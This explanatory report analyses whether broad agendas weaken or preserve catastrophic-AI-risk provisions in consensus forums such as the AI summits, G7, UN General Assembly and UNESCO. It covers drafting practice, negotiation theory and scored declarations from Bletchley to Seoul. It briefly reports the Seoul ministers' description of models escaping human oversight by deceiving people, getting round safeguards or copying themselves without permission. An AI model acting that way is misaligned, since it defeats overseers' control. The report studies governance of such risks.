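# Catastrophic AI risk in consensus-based international forums: does a broad agenda crowd it out or make it last?

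## What are these forums, and how do they agree on a text?

Since 2021, governments have agreed several international texts on artificial intelligence. They include a recommendation from UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture; statements by the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies; resolutions of the UN General Assembly; and declarations from the AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. These forums work mainly by consensus, adopting a text without a vote if no participant objects. In some texts governments acknowledge that AI could cause catastrophic harm or slip out of human control, while in others they omit the subject or cover it with a general word such as "trustworthy". The texts also vary in scope, from a single concern to a long list including jobs, energy, culture and development. Policy researchers disagree about whether a long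 list pushes the gravest dangers out of a text or helps to keep them in.

### The four forums

None of the texts these forums have adopted on AI is legally binding on governments. The forums differ in who belongs to them, who sets the agenda and how easily one country can block a text.

| Forum | Members | Who sets the agenda | How it adopts a text | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | No fixed membership; the host invites governments, companies and others | The host government | Governments negotiate a declaration and choose whether to endorse it | None; a political statement |
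| G7 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US; the EU also takes part | The presidency, which passes to another member each year | Leaders' advisers negotiate; the group never votes | None; a political statement |
| UN General Assembly | 193 states | Member states, UN organs and earlier resolutions | By consensus for about 80% of resolutions, otherwise by majority vote | A recommendation, except on the UN's own budget and administration |
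| UNESCO | 194 states, including the US until the end of December 2026 | Its General Conference of member states | Experts draft, a committee of governments negotiates, the General Conference adopts | A recommendation that asks states to take legislative or other steps |

The summits have the least formal structure. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, considered it a strength that the summits met regularly without a formal framework, but warned that later hosts might lack the early hosts' expertise in advanced AI safety. In a follow-up, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, found that the series still relied on informal rules, host-driven agendas and an improvised secretariat, although governments had by then arranged hosts through 2028. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, according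 to Partnership on AI's *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva*.

The G7 has a fixed membership, but it has no legal existence or permanent secretariat, as the French foreign ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2025) explains. The country that holds the presidency hosts the summit, provides the resources for the year's work and decides which outsiders to invite. The leaders' personal advisers, known as "sherpas", prepare the final declaration. France holds the presidency in 2026 and the United States takes over in 2027. In the G7, as at the summits, one host can therefore put a subject at the top of the agenda and the next host can drop it.

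The General Assembly's agenda changes more slowly. Any member state can propose a new item, but most resolutions recur every year or every few years under the same item, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' handbook on the Assembly. UNESCO is slower still. Its member states decided in November 2021 to revise a 1974 recommendation on education, and the work took about two years of expert drafting and negotiation in a special intergovernmental committee, according to UNESCO's *Draft text of the revised 1974 Recommendation concerning Education for International Understanding*. The United States will leave UNESCO in December 2026, according to UN News' *UN laments US withdrawal from its educational and cultural agency* (2025) and BBC News' *Trump administration pulls US out of Unesco again*, and will have no seat in the next such negotiation unless it rejoins.

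Recommendations still have some influence. UNESCO's *Recommendation concerning Education for International Understanding, Cooperation and Peace* (1974) asked states to give effect to its principles through "whatever legislative or other steps may be required". UN resolutions are generally recommendations too, but they also give instructions to the UN's own staff, according to *Guidelines for United Nations Resolutions* (2020) from UNITAR, the UN's training institute for diplomats. The United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN* bases its case for consensus on the fact that recommendations are not legally binding. A government that voted against a recommendation is less likely to carry it out, so a text that everybody accepted has the best chance of being acted on.

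### Severe risk as a subject for diplomats

From here on, "severe risk" means the risk of catastrophic harm from AI, such as mass casualties or lasting loss of human control. One example is a terrorist group using an AI model to design a biological weapon. Another is loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The term does not cover biased hiring software or lost jobs, though these can do great damage. A severe-risk provision is a sentence or clause in an international text that names severe risk or commits someone to act on it.

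Great-power rivalry is the most obvious of several reasons diplomats find the subject awkward. The danger comes mostly from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and companies in the United States and China build most of these models. A promise to restrain frontier AI therefore mainly affects two rivals, and each has reason to wonder whether the other will keep it. *Do AI summits work?* (2026), a comment from the London think tank Chatham House, calls a global agreement without both countries "a non-starter" and describes laboratories in both as racing for advantage.

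Most other governments have no frontier developer to restrain. Many want access to the technology, along with capacity-building, meaning help to acquire the computing power, skills and institutions to use and govern it. The United Nations promises on its page for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance that governance will reflect the priorities of all nations, "not just the most technologically advanced". To a delegate who came for computing power, a meeting confined to catastrophe can look like rich countries discussing their own problem. Velasco and colleagues likewise wrote in their 2025 memo that a summit on safety alone might seem fixed on the negatives and neglect what AI could do for people.

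Governments also disagree about the hazards. Chatham House reported scientists' warnings of growing real-world evidence of severe risks, from cyberattacks to biological weapons. A government can accept that evidence and still regard loss of control as speculation, or take both seriously and refuse to discuss military systems. A general word such as "safe" lets governments avoid arguing about these differences.

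### Two claims about broad agendas

Critics of broad agendas say that severe risk gets crowded out. Negotiators have limited time, ministers have limited attention, and each government can press only so many demands. Each added subject uses up some of this capacity, until the provision on severe risk shrinks to a phrase or disappears. During the New Delhi summit of February 2026, Chatham House experts called it "too crowded a platform, with too many agendas". They wrote that safety and security had once defined the summits but now had to compete with promises to speed up and spread AI.

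Defenders of broad agendas answer that a narrow text attracts few supporters and so does not last. A government with no frontier AI developer in its country has little reason to care about a declaration on severe risk alone. If the same declaration also offers something it wants, it may sign, defend the whole text later and help keep the severe-risk provision in the next one. Velasco and colleagues expected a narrow scope to allow concentrated progress on risk and a wider one to draw in more participants. They proposed two tracks, one on advanced AI for the countries and companies that build it, and another on public benefits with a wider range of participants.

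Neither source offers much of a test of its argument. The Chatham House comment was a forecast by experienced observers, published while the New Delhi summit was still under way, and the Oxford memo was advice to governments based on workshops and past practice. Critics also talk mostly about how strong a provision is, while defenders talk mostly about how long it survives. A broad agenda could therefore weaken a provision and also make it last longer.

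### From first draft to adoption

At a summit, the host normally writes the first draft, and in the G7 the presidency does. In the General Assembly, a member state usually writes the draft and becomes its sponsor. *Action Phase*, a United Nations guide to decision-making, explains that other delegations can ask for changes, but only the sponsors can make them until the draft comes up for decision. The drafter has an advantage because others must argue to remove a subject from the draft or to add one.

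Delegates then go through the draft line by line. The United Nations' *Drafting Resolutions* describes the routine for a long and disputed text. The chair reads out a passage; if nobody proposes a change, it counts as provisionally agreed. If delegates cannot settle a dispute within a reasonable time, the chair puts square brackets round the contested words and moves on. An invented sentence might look like this after a first reading:

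> Participants [commit to] [encourage] the testing of frontier AI models for [catastrophic] risks before release.

Some delegations here want the text to make a promise, others want it only to encourage, and at least one wants the word "catastrophic" removed. On the second reading, the committee discusses only the bracketed text. By then, a delegation that objected may have consulted its government, made a private deal, or seen enough of the whole text to stop worrying about one word. A strong convention discourages delegations from reopening agreed text. But the agreement is provisional, because many delegations will not approve any part until they have seen the whole. They can therefore still trade a concession on one subject for a gain on another.

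The drafters may also circulate a compilation text, which labels each proposed change with the country or group that wants it. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs gives the example of a fictional resolution on chocolate, in which the European Union and the G-77, the main bloc of developing countries, both ask to delete the word "Swiss". Such documents show who asked for what, unlike the adopted text.

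When negotiators can't agree on new wording, they fall back on agreed language, which is wording reused from an earlier adopted text because governments have already accepted it. The Swiss handbook ranks such wording roughly by authority: wording from a resolution the Assembly adopted by consensus carries more weight than wording from one that went to a vote, and wording from the Assembly outranks wording from its smaller subsidiary bodies. For example, in March 2024 delegates to the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs were stuck on a paragraph with two contradictory proposals. According to CND Blog's *Committee of the Whole Friday morning* (2024), Thailand suggested removing every bracket and going back to the original, Russia agreed to return to the "originally agreed language", and the chair declared the matter decided. CND Blog's *Committee of the Whole (CoW) Thursday afternoon* (2026) records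 that two years later China resisted the words "bolster transparency and accountability" because the drug conventions did not contain them, while the United States wanted to keep "bolster transparency" because it had been in the original draft.

This habit can both hinder and help efforts to address severe risk. A new subject has no accepted wording, so its supporters must win agreement on every phrase. Once a phrase is agreed, it is easy to repeat but takes effort to remove. This is as true of vague phrases as of precise ones, so negotiators who want something stronger have to explain why the old wording is no longer enough.

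The silence procedure comes near the end of a negotiation. The chair or sponsor circulates the tentative text with a deadline, and if no government objects in time, it counts as agreed. During the pandemic the General Assembly also used the procedure to adopt decisions, allowing at least 72 hours for objections. Muhammad-Bande (2020), then the Assembly's president, circulated a Secretariat paper on what could follow an objection: more consultations, a revised draft, or a vote. In June 2020 the procedure failed publicly over a declaration for the 75th anniversary of the UN Charter. The Hindu's *UN declaration delayed over climate text* reported that the United States broke silence over a paragraph on climate, just after negotiators had settled a dispute over a phrase that India and others found too close to Chinese government thought. The objection to that one paragraph held up the entire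 declaration, and a longer agenda gives every government more paragraphs to object to.

A government that dislikes parts of a text can still let it pass by consensus and read out its reservations afterwards. The United Nations guide adds that a strong preference for consensus gives each delegation something close to a veto, which many use to extract concessions. In the General Assembly, the threat of a vote checks this power, because a lone objector may lose both the vote and the concessions it has already won. The G7 has no such check. At an AI summit, a government can decline to endorse the declaration, and the host can still publish it with the names of the governments that endorsed it. The declaration then loses a supporter, perhaps a very important one.

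If participants do not agree on a text, the chair may issue a summary on the chair's own authority. Because participants have not approved the wording, the summary can describe severe risk more frankly than a consensus text could, but it also gives later negotiators little to build on. Delegations may instead postpone the matter, and in the General Assembly they sometimes adopt a short procedural decision that asks for more consultations at a later session. Governments that agree with one another can also publish their own text outside the forum as a like-minded group.

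### Six ways a provision weakens

A severe-risk provision can lose force at any of these stages. The examples below are invented.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "We will train more teachers. We commit to test frontier AI models for help with biological weapons." | "We will train more teachers." |
| Replacement by a general word | "We commit to test frontier AI models for help with biological weapons." | "We commit to test frontier AI models for trustworthiness." |
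| Weaker verb | "We commit to test frontier AI models for help with biological weapons." | "We note the value of testing frontier AI models for help with biological weapons." |
| Scope exclusion | "We commit to test frontier AI models for help with biological weapons." | "We commit to test frontier AI models, except those for military or research use, for help with biological weapons." |
| Move to an annex | Paragraph 4: "We commit to test frontier AI models for help with biological weapons." | Paragraph 4: "Interested participants may take up the measures in the annex." The commitment to test now stands in the annex. |
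| Balancing clause | "We commit to test frontier AI models for help with biological weapons." | "We commit to test frontier AI models for help with biological weapons, while ensuring that tests do not hold back innovation or access to technology." |

Deletion is the most complete of these changes and the hardest to prove. If a declaration doesn't mention loss of control, negotiators may have deleted a passage on it, or nobody may have proposed one. Only an earlier draft or a participant's account can show which happened.

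A general word such as "safe" is harder to judge. Negotiators may use it to conceal a weakened commitment, or because it is the only wording two camps will both sign, since each can interpret it differently. United Nations editors normally look for unclear phrases, but they accept that "constructive ambiguity" is sometimes deliberate. Supporters of severe-risk provisions can later argue that "safe" must include safety from catastrophe, and their opponents can argue that it never did.

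Verbs in these texts have a recognised order of strength. In the United Nations drafting guide, "requests" is neutral, "calls upon" is stronger, "urges" is stronger again, and "demands" is the most forceful and very rare. "Notes" and "takes note of" are the weakest. According to UNITAR, the General Assembly confirmed in 2001 that they express neither approval nor disapproval. In the UN's internal administration, however, taking note of a report without further comment authorises any step it proposes that the Assembly must decide on and existing funds can cover. Delegates dispute these words even on technical subjects. At the fiftieth General Conference of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), China's representative objected to a paragraph that urged states to "implement" guidance, because the guidance was still being written.

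A scope exclusion keeps the wording of a promise but reduces what it covers. The loss can be large if the exempt systems are among the most dangerous, and readers who see only the main sentence quoted will miss it. Moving a promise to an annex also keeps its wording, but can turn a promise by everyone into an offer to whoever is interested. UN drafters can make a milder change of this kind by moving text from a resolution's operative paragraphs, which set out what the body has decided, to its preamble, which gives the background and where the drafting guide tolerates "some lack of precision".

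The balancing clause is most relevant to the debate over broad agendas. A reluctant government can cite it to justify doing less than the sentence seems to require. But without the clause, that government might have blocked the sentence altogether.

### Rating the texts

The later sections give each text two scores to compare texts from different forums. The scores are this report's own, and no forum uses them.

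| Score | CONTENT: which danger the text names | COMMITMENT: what anyone undertakes to do about it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Absent | None |
| 1 | General safety words, such as "safe" or "trustworthy" | Recognition, such as "we recognise the need for tests" |
| 2 | Severe harm, such as "catastrophic harm" | A named action, such as "we will test models before release" |
| 3 | Specific hazards, such as biological weapons or loss of control | A named action with a body or procedure to carry it out, such as "our safety institutes will run the tests and report each year" |

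Each score is based on the strongest relevant passage in the text. COMMITMENT counts only action on AI safety or severe risk, so a firm promise to train teachers does not raise the score. A phrase like "significant risks" scores 1 for CONTENT unless the surrounding text links it to catastrophic harm. An annex counts if the forum adopted it with the main text.

Under these rules, the hypothetical promise to test models for help with biological weapons scores 3 for CONTENT and 2 for COMMITMENT. Deleting it reduces both scores to 0. Using the general word instead reduces CONTENT to 1, and using the weaker verb reduces COMMITMENT to 1. The scope exclusion, the annex and the balancing clause change neither score, but any of them could remove most of the promise's value, so the scores need a description of such changes beside them. Wording alone also does not show whether a promise had any effect,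 because governments ignore strong promises and sometimes act without a written one. A high score shows that governments were willing to agree to those words, but it is only weak evidence of what happened afterwards.

Agenda breadth is the number of subjects that have their own paragraph or heading in a text. A declaration with separate paragraphs on safety, jobs, energy and health has a breadth of four, even if the safety paragraph lists nine hazards. The count is crude because it gives a line on culture the same weight as a page on development. It also doesn't measure how negotiators divided their time, which is what the crowding-out claim is about.

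A provision is durable if it survives the meeting that produced it, in later texts, reporting duties or standing bodies. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs explains that when the UN General Assembly asks the Secretary-General for a report, it implicitly asks for the item to return to the agenda of a future session. Requests for new reports and decisions to convene working groups can also cost money, and UNITAR lists both among the phrases that may send a draft to the UN's budget officials before adoption. That makes them harder to obtain than an expression of concern. Repeated wording is weaker evidence of durability, because negotiators can copy a phrase from year to year without anyone acting on it. The texts that governments issued in the last months of 2026 are too recent to show whether their provisions will last.

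## Why might a broad agenda weaken provisions on severe risk, or protect them?

Both claims about broad agendas go back to older research on fisheries, farm trade and pollution. Researchers disagreed about what happens when negotiators add a subject to a text or a country to the talks. Most of their evidence concerns binding treaties, so applying it to AI declarations requires care.

### The least enthusiastic party

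In a 1980 book on fisheries in the North-East Atlantic, the political scientist Arild Underdal proposed the "law of the least ambitious programme". If a measure needs the agreement of every significant party, and the parties consider it "only on its own merits", they will adopt no more than the least enthusiastic party accepts. Hovi and Sprinz (2006), in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, set out its assumptions: a decision requires everyone's consent, governments weigh the consequences of each option, and each government cares only about its own gains. Under this law, if nine governments would promise to test frontier AI models before release but a tenth would only recognise the value of tests, all ten would agree only to recognise the value of tests.

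Underdal later limited the law to indispensable parties. A summit declaration can go ahead without a small state that has no frontier developer, but much less easily without the United States or China.

Critics of broad agendas can cite this law, but it also applies to a consensus text on a single subject, which can go no further than its least enthusiastic party will accept. A broader agenda weakens the text further only if it brings in a less enthusiastic government or gives a reluctant one more to object to. The condition "only on its own merits" also excludes the case that defenders of broad agendas have in mind, in which a government accepts a measure it dislikes because it gains elsewhere in the text. Underdal accepted that arguments, side-payments and political pressure can move a reluctant party, but thought international negotiation still favoured the opponents of new commitments.

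### Time, attention and vague words

If a drafting group has 24 hours to finish a declaration, it can give four subjects six hours each, but twelve subjects only two hours each. The number of possible trades grows faster than the number of subjects, since four subjects make 6 pairs and twelve make 66. For each pair, a delegation may have to ask its ministries what a concession on one subject is worth on the other. Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, warned that unintended complexity, information needs and transaction costs (the time and effort of reaching a deal) can upset the expected gains from adding issues. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, point out that the economists who first recommended joining issues also stressed these costs.

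Delegations spend more time on some subjects than on others, though. A paragraph welcoming AI in schools may take ten minutes. Lack of time will weaken a severe-risk provision mainly when the added subjects are contentious, or when delegates discuss them first.

The order in which proposals are considered can affect the outcome even when there is plenty of time. Hovi and Sprinz imagine a keen party that prefers a strong proposal and a reluctant party that prefers a weak one, though both would rather have either proposal than no deal. If the chair puts the strong proposal first, the reluctant party rejects it, knowing that the keen party will then accept the weak one. If the chair puts the weak proposal first, the keen party rejects it, knowing that the reluctant party will then accept the strong one. This happens only if neither party can credibly threaten to reject the second proposal.

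Tired negotiators can also agree on a vague word such as "trustworthy" instead of bargaining over how far to weaken a commitment. The more varied the group, the more meanings the word has to cover. Delegates also have more reason to choose such a word when they have many other paragraphs to finish.

### Joining subjects in one bargain

A broad agenda might protect provisions on severe risk through issue linkage, which means joining two subjects in one bargain. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, observed that most of the well-known attempts at linkage looked like efforts by strong countries to carry their bargaining power from one subject into others. They added a rationale from the economics of exchange, in which two countries that value two subjects differently can both gain if each concedes on the one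 it cares less about. For example, a government worried about loss of control might offer help with computing power to one that wants it and has no strong view on loss of control, in return for support on that issue.

Sebenius gave a less one-sided account. A negotiation's zone of possible agreement is the set of deals that all the parties prefer to no deal. Adding an issue can create or enlarge this zone, but it can also shrink or destroy it, or just benefit the stronger side. The number of subjects on an agenda therefore doesn't show whether its breadth helps or hinders agreement. For example, help with computing power might bring a hesitant government into a text on severe risk, while a paragraph on military AI might drive out a government that would otherwise have signed.

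Haas (1980), in *Why Collaborate?*, gave knowledge a larger role, arguing that as governments learn more and their aims change, they redefine what counts as an issue and which issues belong together. A health ministry that comes to see AI-designed pathogens as part of pandemic preparedness will support a provision on them without asking for anything in return. This support may well outlast a bargain over money because it does not depend on continued payments.

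### Farm trade as a test of linkage

Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, tested the idea on American agricultural trade negotiations with Japan and the European Union from 1970 to 1999. Farm lobbies make concessions unusually hard in this area. Davis found that Japan and the EU opened their farm markets more readily when an institution tied agricultural and industrial issues together. The method and figures below come from an earlier working paper on the same negotiations, Davis (2001), *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions*.

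Davis treated each negotiation over one product as a separate case, such as the talks of 1977–78 on Japan's beef quota, and classed the outcome as no, minor or major liberalisation. Each of the 267 cases also received a score for linkage:

| Score | Type of negotiation |
|---|---|
| 0 | Talks on agriculture alone |
| 1 | Talks on several sectors with only a loose tie between them |
| 2 | The Tokyo Round of world trade talks (1973–79) |
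| 3 | The Uruguay Round (1986–94), and legal complaints that covered industry and agriculture together |

A regression for ranked outcomes then separated the effect of linkage from the effects of American threats, budget pressure, economic growth and domestic politics. Moving from no linkage to the strongest linkage raised the estimated probability of major liberalisation by 70 percentage points (give or take 11) for Japan and by 41 points for the EU.

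The Tokyo and Uruguay Rounds of world trade talks had broad agendas, and each was in principle a single package. But the Tokyo Round ended in ten agreements that governments could choose among, so a government could take the industrial gains and leave agriculture aside. In the Uruguay Round, Latin American governments walked out of a 1990 meeting in Brussels and refused to negotiate on anything until the large economies offered a serious deal on agriculture. The following year Arthur Dunkel, head of the world trade body GATT, put every subject into one draft. Japan's exporters endorsed the draft and pressed their government to be more flexible on farm products, and Japan eventually gave way even on rice. By contrast, when Japan negotiated over the fish trade in 1998, it did so in APEC, a forum of Asian and Pacific economies whose members could set their own pace in each sector. Japanese business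 kept largely silent, and the government refused even a small concession.

A broad agenda therefore achieved little in these talks unless governments believed that its parts would all be agreed or all fail. Conconi and Perroni (2000), in *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations*, use the term "negotiation tie-in" for a requirement that agreements span several subjects. An AI declaration has a tie-in only at signature, when a government endorses the whole text or none of it. Because the text is not binding, each government can later act on only the paragraphs it likes. Linkage may therefore improve the wording of a severe-risk provision more than it improves how governments act on it.

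About 21 of Davis's Japanese cases and 26 of the European ones come from the Uruguay Round, so anything else unusual about that round could account for part of the effect. Farm reform also gained a rich domestic ally in the exporters, and it is hard to name a comparable ally for severe-risk provisions in most countries. The results are also evidence against expecting a large coalition to prevail by its size, since Japan was about 42 percentage points less likely to agree to major liberalisation when several countries demanded it than when the United States did so alone.

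### Start small, or invite everyone?

A host can add subjects to attract more governments, so the argument about agendas overlaps with one about membership. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) argued that an agreement becomes "deeper", meaning that it demands more of its members, if it starts with a few committed states and admits others over time. Its evidence came from the history of the European Union and twenty environmental agreements.

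Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, illustrates their reasoning with eleven states ranked from most to least willing to cut pollution. If all eleven vote on a single limit, the sixth state's preference wins because it is in the middle. If the five most willing states form their own group, the third state's preference wins, and the limit is much stricter. The founders can then admit others as they become willing to accept a strict limit.

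Gilligan replied that this trade-off arises only if every member must adopt the same policy. In Gilligan's model, one state proposes a list of members and a separate level of effort for each, and the deal takes effect once all the listed states accept it. A reluctant state can then join with a light duty without reducing anybody else's. If it is kept out, the group only loses its contribution, and a larger group may even make deeper commitments than a small one. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change is one agreement that set different emission levels for different members.

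AI declarations usually ask all participants to make the same commitments, so the trade-off does arise. Drafters could avoid it by assigning different commitments to different countries. Countries with frontier developers could promise to test models, while others promised to report incidents or share research. The two tracks that Velasco and colleagues proposed would allow this division. Dividing commitments would not help much if a country with leading developers accepted only a token duty, because the text would then have many signatures but cover little of the danger.

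Gilligan's model covers benefits that countries outside an agreement also enjoy, such as cleaner air. Protection from an AI catastrophe is largely this kind of benefit. A government that signs nothing is still safer if other countries test their models, so it has little reason to take on duties itself. But the founders of a capacity-building fund can reserve it for governments that sign, so attaching the fund to the severe-risk provision gives an indifferent government a reason to join.

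Later research complicates the choice between small and large groups. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) drew on a large set of international agreements in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* and called the supposed dilemma "too simple and probably misleading", because depth has several dimensions, including how specific an agreement is. A large group might accept an explicit reference to biological weapons but refuse to report each year on its tests, or the reverse. This is a reason to score CONTENT and COMMITMENT separately. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of world trade rules, also separates the depth members agree to on paper from the depth shown in their behaviour.

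Whether an agreement is the first or a follow-up may also matter. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that large groups sacrifice depth in an initial trade agreement, when members' preferences differ most, and expect no such trade-off in follow-up agreements. If AI texts follow the same pattern, the first broad declaration should lose the most depth and later ones less.

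### What makes a provision last

*A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* shows that an agreement with more members need not last longer, although defenders of broad agendas expect large coalitions to keep a provision alive. In its model of agreements on public goods such as climate protection, the choice is between narrow agreements that are deep and long-lived and broad ones that are shallow and short-lived. "Broad" here refers to the number of members, and a coalition in the model can also start small and grow, so the result does not settle how a long list of subjects would affect an agreement's depth or lifespan.

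Consensus can prevent an ambitious provision from being adopted, but it can also protect one already in force. Hovi and Sprinz explain that the least enthusiastic party has the final say before a rule is adopted, but if the rule then stays in force until everyone agrees to change it, its keenest supporter can block its repeal. They suggest that this is why not even the United States could remove climate change from the international agenda.

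An AI declaration gets little of this protection. The next host starts a new draft, so supporters of last year's sentence have to win it again, and the least enthusiastic government can veto it again. Supporters can cite the agreed language, but only as an argument. A standing body, a recurring agenda item or a reporting duty continues unless its opponents act to stop it. If broad bargains do make severe-risk provisions last, they probably do so by creating arrangements like these, which cost money and need wide support, much more than by adding signatures to a statement.

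### A worked example

The following example has invented numbers. A text contains a severe-risk provision of strength *x* and a capacity-building fund of size *k*. Both run from 0 (absent) to 1 (as strong or as large as anyone has proposed). Three groups of governments value the text differently:

| Group | Payoff from signing |
|---|---|
| Worried states | 6*x* − 2*k* + 1 |
| Developing states | −2*x* + 4*k* + 1 |
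| Reluctant AI power | −3*x* − *k* + 1 |

The worried states want a strong provision but dislike paying for the fund. The developing states want the fund and find the provision a mild burden. The AI power dislikes both. The 1 at the end of each line is the value of having any joint text. If they fail to agree, everyone gets 0, so a group signs if its payoff is at least 0.

Suppose the AI power stays outside. Without a fund, the developing states' payoff is −2*x* + 1, which falls to 0 when *x* reaches 1/2, so no stronger provision is possible. With a full fund, their payoff is −2*x* + 5, so they accept even *x* = 1, though a fund of 1/4 would be enough for that. The worried states also prefer the full provision with the full fund, which gives them 5, to the strongest narrow text, which gives them 4.

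Now suppose the text needs the AI power's consent. The power's payoff is at least 0 only if *x* is no greater than (1 − *k*)/3. This limit is 1/3 without a fund but falls to 1/6 with a fund of 1/2, because the power's dislike of the fund makes it less willing to accept the provision. Once the fund exceeds 3/4, the zone of possible agreement disappears, because the power accepts only a provision so weak that the worried states would rather have no agreement.

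| Who must agree | Size of fund | Strongest possible provision |
|---|---|---|
| Worried and developing states | 0 | 1/2 |
| Worried and developing states | 1 | 1 |
| All three groups | 0 | 1/3 |
| All three groups | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| All three groups | 1 | No agreement |

The same fund helps in one negotiation and hurts in the other because the two differ in who holds a veto. The effect also depends on what the veto holder thinks of the added subject. For example, if recipients spent the fund on the AI power's own chips and models, the power's payoff might be −3*x* + *k* + 1. A full fund would then raise the strongest possible provision from 1/3 to 2/3, even though the power kept its veto.

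These figures are upper limits, and the drafter may aim lower. In the case without the AI power, suppose the host offers a draft that the others can only accept or refuse. A worried host would choose *x* = 1 and a fund of 1/4, the smallest fund that the developing states accept. A developing host would choose a full fund and *x* = 1/6, the weakest provision for which the worried states still sign. Without a fund, *x* would be 1/2 under a worried host and 0 under a developing one. The fund strengthens the provision under either host, but the choice of host makes a larger difference.

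The example leaves out several parts of the dispute. Its negotiators have unlimited time, so the fund cannot distract them from the provision. Everyone reads the text the same way, which rules out vague wording. The groups meet only once, so the example cannot show whether a provision would last. The payoffs also don't depend on how much of the danger a text covers. If the AI power's companies accounted for three-quarters of the danger, a full-strength text that the power did not sign would cover only a quarter of it. A text of strength 1/3 that the power did sign might then do more good.

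### Evidence that would separate the two claims

A broad declaration with a weak provision on severe risk proves little by itself about the effect of a broad agenda, since the provision might have been just as weak in a short text, or absent. Comparing texts is more useful, and the results should differ depending on whether a broad agenda weakens such provisions or protects them.

| Evidence | If broad agendas crowd severe risk out | If broad agendas protect it |
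|---|---|---|
| Successive texts from one forum | Scores for CONTENT or COMMITMENT fall as agenda breadth rises, even when the same governments take part | Scores hold or rise as breadth rises, and more governments sign |
| Drafts and negotiators' accounts | Delegates cut or blur the severe-risk wording while they settle other subjects | Delegates accept the severe-risk wording in return for something else in the text |
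| Shorter texts by some of the same governments | The same governments accept stronger wording when they have fewer subjects to settle | The shorter text attracts few governments that were not already worried, and later hosts drop it |
| Later texts and standing bodies | The provision loses force each time negotiators add a subject | Governments that first signed for other reasons defend the provision, and it survives under a host with little interest in it |
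| Removal of the other subject, such as a fund | The severe-risk provision recovers | The severe-risk provision loses supporters |

Some findings would count against each claim. If one reluctant power weakens the provision as much in a text with two subjects as in a text with twelve, its veto is a likelier cause than the length of the agenda. If a provision survives only because later drafters habitually reuse agreed language, while the governments that gained from the original bargain take no interest in it, then issue linkage did not preserve it.

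## What happened to severe risk in the summit declarations from Bletchley to New Delhi?

Governments described severe risk in detail at the first two AI summits. The declarations of the next two summits do not mention it, although 26 of the 28 countries that endorsed the first declaration also endorsed the fourth. The lead host changed each time: the United Kingdom in November 2023, South Korea in May 2024, France in February 2025 and India in February 2026.

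| Text | Signatories | US, UK and China | Breadth | CONTENT | COMMITMENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | 28 countries and the EU | All three | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Seoul Declaration, by leaders (2024) | 10 countries and the EU | US and UK only | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement (2024) | 27 countries and the EU | US and UK only | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (2024) | 16 companies at first | No governments | 1 | 2 | 3 |
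| Paris Statement (2025) | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | China only | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| New Delhi Declaration (2026) | 87 countries, the EU and the UN's agricultural development fund | All three | 7 | 1 | 1 |

The breadth figures exclude opening and closing paragraphs, and paragraphs on cooperation between governments or forums, because every declaration has them. The signatory figures come from the lists published with the declarations. Other counts are slightly higher. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64 for Paris, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91 for New Delhi.

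### Naming catastrophe at Bletchley

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) covered more than safety. It begins with the opportunities of AI, then covers public services, bias and privacy, and it includes a passage on helping developing countries build AI capacity. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, nonetheless contrasts Paris with "an exclusive focus on safety" at the earlier summits.

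The Bletchley Declaration's central paragraphs are about frontier AI. The governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The declaration scores 3 for CONTENT because it names loss of control, though cautiously. China and the United States both accepted the declaration's wording.

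The governments made more modest promises, resolving to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety, to build "risk-based policies" in their own countries and to meet again in 2024. These are named actions, but the declaration did not give any body a task to report on, so COMMITMENT is 2. The declaration also has several balancing clauses. Governments would act "as appropriate", their policies could differ with national circumstances, and they should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation.

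### Seoul's thresholds

Six months later, the Seoul summit produced separate texts for leaders, ministers and companies. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains the leaders' and ministers' texts. The leaders kept to general terms such as "safe, secure, and trustworthy". In an annex, they stated a "shared ambition to develop an international network" for the science of AI safety.

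The ministers were much more specific. They wrote of "severe risks" instead of repeating the word "catastrophic", and they gave examples. One was a model that could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making or using chemical or biological weapons. Another was a model that could escape human oversight, for example by deceiving people, getting round its safeguards or copying itself without permission. No other declaration in the series describes loss of control so concretely.

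The ministers also planned to define thresholds, the points at which a model's risks would be severe unless somebody reduced them. One possible threshold is a model's ability to guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen. Without agreed thresholds, two governments can both oppose "severe risk" and still disagree about which models pose it. The ministers would work on the thresholds with companies, researchers and civil society, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit. They also planned to share test data and write testing guidelines through their AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. These plans give the statement a COMMITMENT score of 3.

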